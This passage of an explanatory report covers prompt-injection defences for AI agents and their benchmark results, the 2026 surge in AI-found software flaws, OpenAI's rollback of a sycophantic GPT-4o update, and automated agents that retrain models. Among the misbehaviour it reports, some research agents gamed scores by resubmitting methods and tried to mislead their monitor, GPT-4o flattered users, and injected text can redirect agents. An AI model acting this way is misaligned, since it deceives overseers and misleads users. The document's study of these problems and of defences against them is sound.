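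Training has nevertheless made a large difference. *Trident* (2026) tested defences for agents, which are models that act through tools such as e-mail or banking software. One of its tests was AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 tasks with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 909 attacks without any outside defence, whereas 34.1 percent succeeded against one using the older GPT-4.1. On ReplanInject, a new test in which the material also helps determine what the agent should do, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded even against Sonnet 4.5. A low success rate for attacks is also weaker than the guarantee a parameterised query gives, because an attacker can keep trying.

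### Letting ordinary code decide

If the model can still be confused, the software around it can limit what a confused model can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. This rule extends least privilege by making the agent's permissions depend on what it has read. The researchers described six design patterns that follow the rule to different degrees.

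| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the results cannot affect the model |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the details of a planned action, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document |
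| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | Distort the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Distort values within the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

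Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also applied the patterns to screening CVs. In the simplest design, one model reads all the CVs together, so hidden text in one can raise its author's ranking or discredit other applicants. In a safer design, a separate model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form with entries such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the forms. Hidden text can still exaggerate its author's experience, as an ordinary lie could, but it can no longer affect anyone else's form. The recruiter loses some flexibility, because the forms leave out anything that does not fit their fields.

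The fullest version of this approach is CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an agent to e-mail today's appointments to a manager. A privileged model, which sees the request but not the calendar, writes a short program along these lines:

```
events = read_calendar("today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", events)
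send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. The quarantined model reads the appointments but has no tools, so text hidden in one of them can make the summary false but cannot add a fourth line to the program or change the recipient. As with a parameterised query, the system fixes the structure before the untrusted text arrives. Unlike a database, which only compares the visitor's text with its records, the quarantined model has to interpret the appointments, so it can still be misled.

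CaMeL also checks the values themselves. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the interpreter attaches information to each value, which security policies can use to block a tool call. For example, a policy might block sending a private file to an address that came from an outsider's e-mail. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) compared defences on four properties and rated CaMeL as fully enforcing two of them, the protection of the agent's instructions and of its data flows.

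### The price in lost usefulness

*Trident* compares CaMeL with other designs, including the paper's own. One is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and ordinary code enforces rules based on those labels. In Progent, a model writes the agent's permissions and updates them as results come in. The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Where a design asks the user for approval, the attack figures assume that the user always agrees.

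| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 34.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 25.8% | 0.1% |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5% | 3.1% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 4.6% |
| *Trident* | 68.0% | 0.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. With Sonnet 4.5, it cut the completion rate from 86.6 to 46.4 percent without measurably improving security, because the undefended agent had already resisted every attack in the test. CaMeL's guarantee would matter against new attacks that the test did not include. Much of the drop in completed tasks may come from CaMeL's policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that switching them on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. An agent built on Garby's design performed about as well with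 its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeL did much worse on ReplanInject, where part of the plan in 43 of the 45 tasks depends on material the agent has not yet read. For example, a manager might forward a caterer's e-mail and ask the agent to do whatever the caterer requests. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 7.4 percent of the tasks when there was no attack. Of its 1,215 runs with that model, with and without attacks, it completed the task in 116. In another 574, the policy blocked a harmless step because that step depended on untrusted data.

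*Trident* lets outside text influence the plan only through answers from a limited set. A yes-or-no answer, for example, carries one bit. If the planning model receives at most *b* bits from untrusted text, including signals such as a refused request, an attacker can steer it among at most 2<sup>b</sup> courses of action, with everything else held fixed. The team proved this limit and checked the proof by computer. But the limit can be very loose. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for other signals, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million courses of action. The researchers attributed their results to hiding the raw text, restricting the agent's permissions and asking the user, rather than to the limit.

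Under attack, this design completed between 54 and 74 percent of ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, but up to 4.8 percent succeeded if the user approved everything. Results with real users would probably fall in between, since the agent asked for approval about once per task and users might tire of checking. The same team designed the defence and the test, so independent results would be useful.

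Some requests make it impossible to separate instructions from data. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an e-mail says, the sender's text becomes instructions, and no policy can always tell which of them the user would have wanted. Similarly, parameterised queries would not protect a site that invited strangers to write their own database commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend agents for particular applications, and think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current types of language model.

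Developers can already try some of these designs. FIDES, for example, has a released version that runs on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, although the release does not show how many products use it. The added expense of running a defence may slow adoption. Parameterised queries require little work from programmers and still took years to become normal on websites, while Rust saved Android's developers time. By contrast, an average AgentDojo run with GPT-4.1 cost 1.2 cents without a defence, 3.4 cents with CaMeL and 11.9 cents with *Trident*, and both defended agents completed fewer tasks when nobody was attacking them.

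## The surge of AI-found software flaws in 2026

Disclosure deadlines and monthly patches date from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of work. In 2026 AI models became good enough at reading source code to do much of that work, and reports of flaws more than doubled. This surge tested whether the old practices still work when machines search for flaws.

### Why Anthropic held back a model

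On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that Anthropic thought so capable at security research that software makers needed time to prepare. Anthropic's staff had already used it to find thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

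Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that the partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, could use it to search their own products for flaws. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. By letting software makers use the model before everyone else, Anthropic in effect applied coordinated disclosure to a tool instead of a single flaw. The head start is useful only until attackers have a model of similar ability.

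Language models have quickly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that they found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Open-source maintainers, who had been getting mostly worthless machine-written reports, began to get good ones.

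### How many flaws

Hendrix and Faler (2026, *Bugmageddon?*) noted that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July release, then a record. Greig (2026, *Google*) reported that monthly disclosures across all software makers rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

AI is one of several causes of the surge. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished entries and people examining open-source projects that nobody had studied closely before. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the count even if the software is no worse.

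Greig also reported that in September CISA put the year's new CVE entries at more than 67,000, and that experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. The count that reached 100,000 in November exceeds that projection, so either the pace rose sharply in the autumn or that count includes more than CISA's does.

### Google's analysis

The most detailed study of the surge is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Google's researchers counted the flaws disclosed and the flaws exploited each month. They rated each flaw's risk on their own scale and compared the flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the main results for January to August.

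| | Probably found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |
| Lets an attacker run code from a distance | 50% | 26% |

The AI-found flaws were more serious on average because more of them were medium-risk and fewer were low-risk. The share above medium risk was about the same in both groups. The number of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, somewhat faster than the total number of flaws.

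Google thought the difference arose largely because researchers tended to point AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning software broadly. Public records also leave out many cases in which AI helped, so the "other" column probably contains some AI-found flaws.

Attackers also exploited more flaws, an average of 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days, which attackers use before the maker knows about them, rose only from 8 to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. The rest, which makers had already patched and made public, rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. So more than half of the growth came from flaws that already had a fix, like the one used in the WannaCry attack. Google suggested that attackers might be using AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix.

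### How large a share attackers exploit

Findings from the security company VulnCheck, which keeps a list of flaws known to have been exploited, were less alarming. Its researcher Patrick Garrity looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for all flaws (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, July 2026). By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws in the CVE catalogue whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

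Even if attackers exploit the same share of flaws, they exploit more of them as the total grows. At 1.3 percent, they exploit 650 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,300 out of 100,000. Defenders then have twice as many dangerous flaws to fix, and have to pick them out from twice as many that nobody will exploit.

The number of exploited flaws may not have doubled. Google's monthly average rose by about 70 percent. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, and that this number had held steady while the number of published flaws rose. Garrity concluded that AI was, for now, helping defenders more than attackers.

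The percentage could mislead for two reasons. Attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, so the share for 2026 will probably rise as those flaws age. Also, who may issue CVE identifiers affects the total number of flaws but not the number of attacks. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide the number of attacks by the total.

### Reports waiting for a fix

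Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has found in open-source software. As of May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to the projects concerned (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight (Anthropic, 2026).

VulnCheck reached a much bleaker conclusion from Anthropic's public ledger. It counted 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes.

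The ratio of 217 to 37,966, or 0.6 percent, is an unfair measure of maintainers' performance. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines its candidates as every distinct crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone checked them. VulnCheck had itself observed earlier that maintainers had received fewer than 10 percent of the findings, and they could not fix flaws they had not heard about. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products.

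One in eight is the better measure, and it still shows a large backlog, though some of the reports were recent and Anthropic's policy gives maintainers 90 days. The ledger's 217 fixes do not match the 629 patches on Anthropic's own dashboard, and VulnCheck had found a similar mismatch before, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how fast the backlog is growing.

Checking and patching flaws, which people do, are now the slow steps. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and its reviewers had checked only about 6,000 by hand. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Larger organisations can hire help. Hendrix and Faler mention that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found with Mythos.

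Anthropic responded with a free scanning service that open-source projects can choose to join. VulnCheck objected that this leaves maintainers to check the results themselves. It noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

### From patch to exploit

Working out an exploit by comparing patched code with the old version used to take skill and patience. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November Google found an AI tool built to analyse patches and write exploits from them.

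Some attacks now begin very soon after a flaw is published. In early 2026 an AI agent made by Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Google saw one group of attackers using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within a week. In November VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, to see who would attack them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began using five newly published flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers.

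The typical time from disclosure to exploitation is harder to determine. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. These figures cannot describe the same set of flaws, since a median of 80 days means that half took longer. VulnCheck also found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 percent.

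Meanwhile, organisations are taking longer to fix flaws. Verizon found that they had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws detected on their systems that CISA lists as exploited (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*). Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws first.

### Whether 90 days is still the right deadline

AI creates reasons both to shorten and to lengthen the disclosure deadline. If one person's model can find a flaw, somebody else's probably can too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users for less time. VulnCheck has seen AI contribute to cases where several researchers report the same flaw. But maintainers are already behind, and a shorter deadline would make more flaws public before they are patched, just as exploits become easier to write.

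Rescorla's rule for when to publish a flaw shows how these effects compete. In the earlier example, publication was worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery was above 83 percent. If faster exploit-writing doubled the public cost to 200 and left the private cost at 20, that threshold would rise to 91 percent. AI probably raises both the chance of rediscovery and the threshold, and without measurements of either, the rule cannot determine how long the deadline should be.

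Hathaway's article, whose abstract Schneier posted in June, emphasizes repair. It calls for governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate large-scale patching, and for sustained investment in tools that repair flaws automatically. These measures would help under any deadline, although users would still have to install the fixes.

### The November outages

In mid-November 2026, a run of computer outages led many people to suspect that hurried patching was causing them. Hendrix and Faler wrote that the outages suggested this. The evidence supports that explanation for one outage but is inconclusive for the others.

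Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that each organisation gave.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
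| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Routine maintenance |

The NSA's case is the best supported. In October, security researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and officials urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that a source familiar with the outage confirmed this.

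AI's role in finding the flaws is less certain. Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that AI had helped find the PHP flaws, but Matishak wrote that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that prompted the NSA's maintenance.

Microsoft and Apple blamed changes to their own systems, but companies update their systems for many reasons. Microsoft did not explain what its network fix was for, and said AI had not caused the outage. The aviation agency, JPMorgan and Marriott did not mention patching in their explanations. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them.

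Hurried patching could still have played a part in more of them. The 2024 CrowdStrike crash showed how much damage one bad update can do, and organisations that install more updates with less testing should expect more failures. But six outages in a week are not enough to establish a trend, which would require a comparison with the number of failed updates in an ordinary year.

### Mozilla's claim that the flaws will run out

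The surge also bears on whether flaws are sparse or dense. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, argues that defenders can now find all of them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that monthly fixes from all sources rose from 76 in March to 423 in April.

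Mozilla argues that the supply of software flaws is limited and that defenders are getting close to being able to find them all. In its account, automated tools used to miss flaws that an expert could find by reasoning through the code. This favoured attackers, who needed only one such flaw and could spend months looking for it. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview could find every category of flaw that human experts find, and that it saw none that an elite researcher could not have found. Because Firefox is also built in modules that people can understand, Mozilla does not expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds of flaw.

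The 271 flaws do not establish this. They show that a browser experts had searched for years still had hundreds of flaws, which is closer to Schneier's expectation than to Geer's. Geer's frog-pond method works only if the second search finds fewer flaws than the first, but here the second found twelve times as many because the tool had improved. Repeating the search with the same model and effort would provide better evidence. Even then, a model that finds flaws in every category may miss many others in each.

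Commenters on *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) raised other objections. One pointed out that most of the 271 were not zero-days. Another asked whether Mozilla was changing how it writes code, since otherwise it would be patching something similar the next month.

The second objection is more serious because developers keep adding flaws. In the earlier example based on OpenBSD, a program that gained ten flaws a year settled at about 37. If AI let its developers remove flaws ten times as fast, it would settle at about four, but an attacker may need only one or two. To get to zero, developers would have to catch new flaws before release. Google's Francis deSouza expects AI to become part of software development in this way and make code harder to exploit than ever, after a "critical window of risk" (deSouza, 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can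 Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*).

People close to the work disagree about how far through that window they are. Hendrix and Faler's list of names for the surge includes two opposite forecasts from the same week in November. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked, while Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away. As with OpenBSD, a fall in Linux patches could mean either that searchers are running out of flaws there or that they have turned to something else.

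Mozilla also qualifies its optimism in a footnote. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may then multiply as fast as the tools can find them.

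## GPT-4o's flattery and how a model's faults are reported and repaired

Developers cannot repair faults in AI models the way Mozilla repairs Firefox. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of its model GPT-4o. Four days later it began moving them back, because the new version flattered people. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

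### How training produced flattery

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. To make an update, staff start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a set of reward signals scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals score accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer, so the balance between them shapes how the model behaves.

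The April update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the frank answer scores 7.2 and the flattering one 5.8. If it counts for 50 percent, the frank answer scores 6 and the flattering one 7. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the main signal's share is below 62.5 percent, so changing the weights can reverse which answer training rewards even if neither signal changes.

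In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI said only that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good review of a software outage (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). But OpenAI called the second account an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed to the flattery.

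### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Concentrated on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
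| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. The testers were uneasy about the update, but its other results were good. OpenAI chose to release it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The trial with a small number of users resembled the staged release that might have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file in 2024. A staged release catches crashes because they are obvious, but users may be happy to be flattered. The trial therefore measured much the same approval that had helped to distort the training, and neither the trial nor the reward signal could guard against flattery unless users disliked it.

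### Taking the update back

The new version reached everyone by Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use and users' feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This mitigated much of the harm while staff prepared to restore the previous version. The restoration began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

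Much of this was ordinary software practice. OpenAI had kept the old version, could switch back to it, and published a review of its mistakes. Switching back was easier than repairing most software, because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers and users had nothing to install. After the CrowdStrike crash, by contrast, each affected computer needed its own repair.

CrowdStrike could supply the value missing from its code, but OpenAI had no faulty line to change. It had to withdraw the whole update, including any improvements, and train another version, which it would again have to test to find out how it behaved.

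OpenAI also changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. The company said it was adding sycophancy to its release tests. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations with each update. It also accepted that its tests would always miss some problems that appear only in real use.

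### Four differences proposed in 2022

Lohn and Hoffman had predicted some of these difficulties in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. They listed four ways that flaws in machine-learning systems differ from flaws in ordinary software, and took many of their examples from image recognition.

They expected fixes to be expensive and incomplete. In one competition to protect an image classifier against subtly altered pictures, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI had left a known bug in an earlier model, GPT-3, because retraining it would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. Cost is now less of an obstacle, since developers usually add a short round of training to an existing model instead of starting again. The expectation that fixes would be incomplete has held up better, as prompt injection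 shows.

Lohn and Hoffman also thought many systems would stay vulnerable because a defence against one attack can make another attack easier. A classifier trained to find hidden tanks, for example, may become easier to fool into detecting tanks that are not there. The British government's policy was not to disclose flaws in products that were vulnerable by design, because fixing one flaw would not make them more secure. If governments applied that policy to AI, users might never learn what risks they were taking.

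Lohn and Hoffman's claim that flaws may be unique to each user now holds for only some systems. A phone that learns its owner's face may have a weakness that no other phone shares. But GPT-4o's users all received the same update, so OpenAI could withdraw it from everyone at once. They expected responsibility for repairs to move from vendors to users, but the opposite has largely happened for models that run on a company's servers.

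The prediction that has proved least accurate is that demonstration attacks would have little practical use. Lohn and Hoffman's example was a pattern painted on a missile launcher, which must fool a camera from every angle, but an attack on a language model can be a paragraph of text that anyone can copy. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, pointed out that even bloggers could maintain working lists of jailbreaks, prompts that make a model break its rules. They compared safety training to patching software one attack at a time, because each repair may leave many similar attacks possible.

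### Specifications, causes and cures

*AI Is Not Software* (2024) argues more broadly that a model has no specification. Programmers write instructions, decide in advance what a program should do in particular cases, and test those cases. A model's developers choose its structure and training data, and an algorithm then "grows" a huge set of numbers that no person has chosen. The essay adds that when a model misbehaves, developers give it further training or reword its instructions rather than correct its training data and training method, which are the nearest thing it has to source code.

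One commenter replied that engineers can surround a model with ordinary software that takes over when the model is likely to be wrong. Car makers similarly calculate how often a steering part will fail and add a spare. The essay's author answered that these methods apply equally well to factories, so they don't justify thinking of AI as software.

GPT-4o had a specification of sorts in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave. It explicitly discourages sycophancy, so OpenAI could tell that the update was faulty. But the Model Spec is written in prose, and in April 2025 nobody had turned the part about sycophancy into a release test.

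Developers can also sometimes trace a fault to its cause and correct the training. In 2026 OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that one reward signal had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. A strong clue was that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as the rest.

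OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than the model before it. OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins, trolls or pigeons unless they were relevant. The company had corrected something like source code, but the correction could help only models trained afterwards.

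Many individual software repairs remove a fault completely, whereas retraining a model usually makes a fault less frequent without ruling it out. After Berkeley's programmers replaced one routine in the finger program, no query could again overrun the memory set aside for it, whatever the query contained. Tests after retraining show only that the fault no longer appears in the prompts somebody tried. People who reject the comparison with software also point to this difference, but they overstate it when they argue that a corrected bug is gone for good. Updates to complex programs often break things that used to work, and a hole in Chrome's sandbox went unnoticed for more than 13 years.

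It is hard to confirm by testing that a fault is rare. If a fault appears in one answer in 100, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37 percent chance of never seeing it. It takes about 300 tries without a fault to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, and about 3 million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. A fault that appears once in a million answers would still appear about 500 times if 500 million people each asked one question. These figures assume that the tester's questions resemble the users'.

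### AI agents that repair models

Testing and retraining take a lot of researchers' time, so several teams have tried to automate them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published in March, describes an agent that reduced sycophancy and some other faults with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a larger test from August, in which agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. The models they repaired were small and open, with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights.

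For each fault, the agents surveyed published research, and then five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the following steps:

1. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
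3. The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program tested the new version and posted its score where all five agents could see it.

The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the training had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, has closed 75 percent of the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each fault, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. With three tests, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. The agents therefore had to improve on every test to score above zero. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent.

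Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

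The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

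Some agents tried to exploit that luck. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score. Other agents tried to mislead the monitor or built training data that imitated the tests. The researchers excluded these attempts from their results and warned that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

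In a separate trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to retrain an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already received some safety training. This retraining closed 65 percent of the gap in 60 hours, while Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released version.

These results weaken the claim that faults in models cannot be repaired systematically. But an agent needs a test before it can improve a score, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may have no test. They also did not check whether the repairs would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

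*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that using AI agents to automate the wider work of making AI safe could lead researchers to conclude that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The risk is greatest where people must judge the agents' work without a reliable test. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing faults that existing tests could measure, but that choice also limits what their results show.

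### Side effects of retraining

Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the models' replies in real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these conversations. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of only 1,617 conversations.

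The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the originals on four tests covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of between 4 and 35 percent. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The researchers had trained the models only to change their tone, but the training also made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

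To check whether retraining itself had caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but warmth is the most likely cause of the errors.

The side effect was also easy to miss. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and four of the five did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Chen and colleagues used the same two tests, plus one of following instructions, to reject repairs that damaged a model's abilities, so their check could have missed a loss of accuracy like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. In the Opus trial, however, the agent had to work on all ten faults together, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made one of the faults significantly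 worse.

Some side effects may be avoidable. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of flawed programming examples could make it deceptive or hostile on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined more than a million responses and found that this side effect appeared late in training, after the model had learned the task. Stopping earlier preserved the new skill and avoided the side effect. Developers would still need to test for the side effect to know when to stop.

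### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it controlled every copy of GPT-4o. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its website, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers or find out who has them. Some owners will never hear of the correction. Others may prefer the old version, particularly if its fault is helping with harmful requests.

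Many owners also retrain open-weight models, which can undo the original developer's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on just 100 harmless examples badly weakened refusals. Even when the researchers chose examples whose effect on the model conflicted least with its safety training, more than 52 percent of harmful requests in a standard test succeeded. An owner who installs a corrected version and then retrains it may therefore lose the correction without noticing.

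Lohn and Hoffman's point about individual systems still applies here. Two models adapted from the same original may behave differently, so a version number does not show whether a particular copy is safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that restores safe behaviour after adaptation without retraining. Someone would still have to apply the patch to each copy and test the result.

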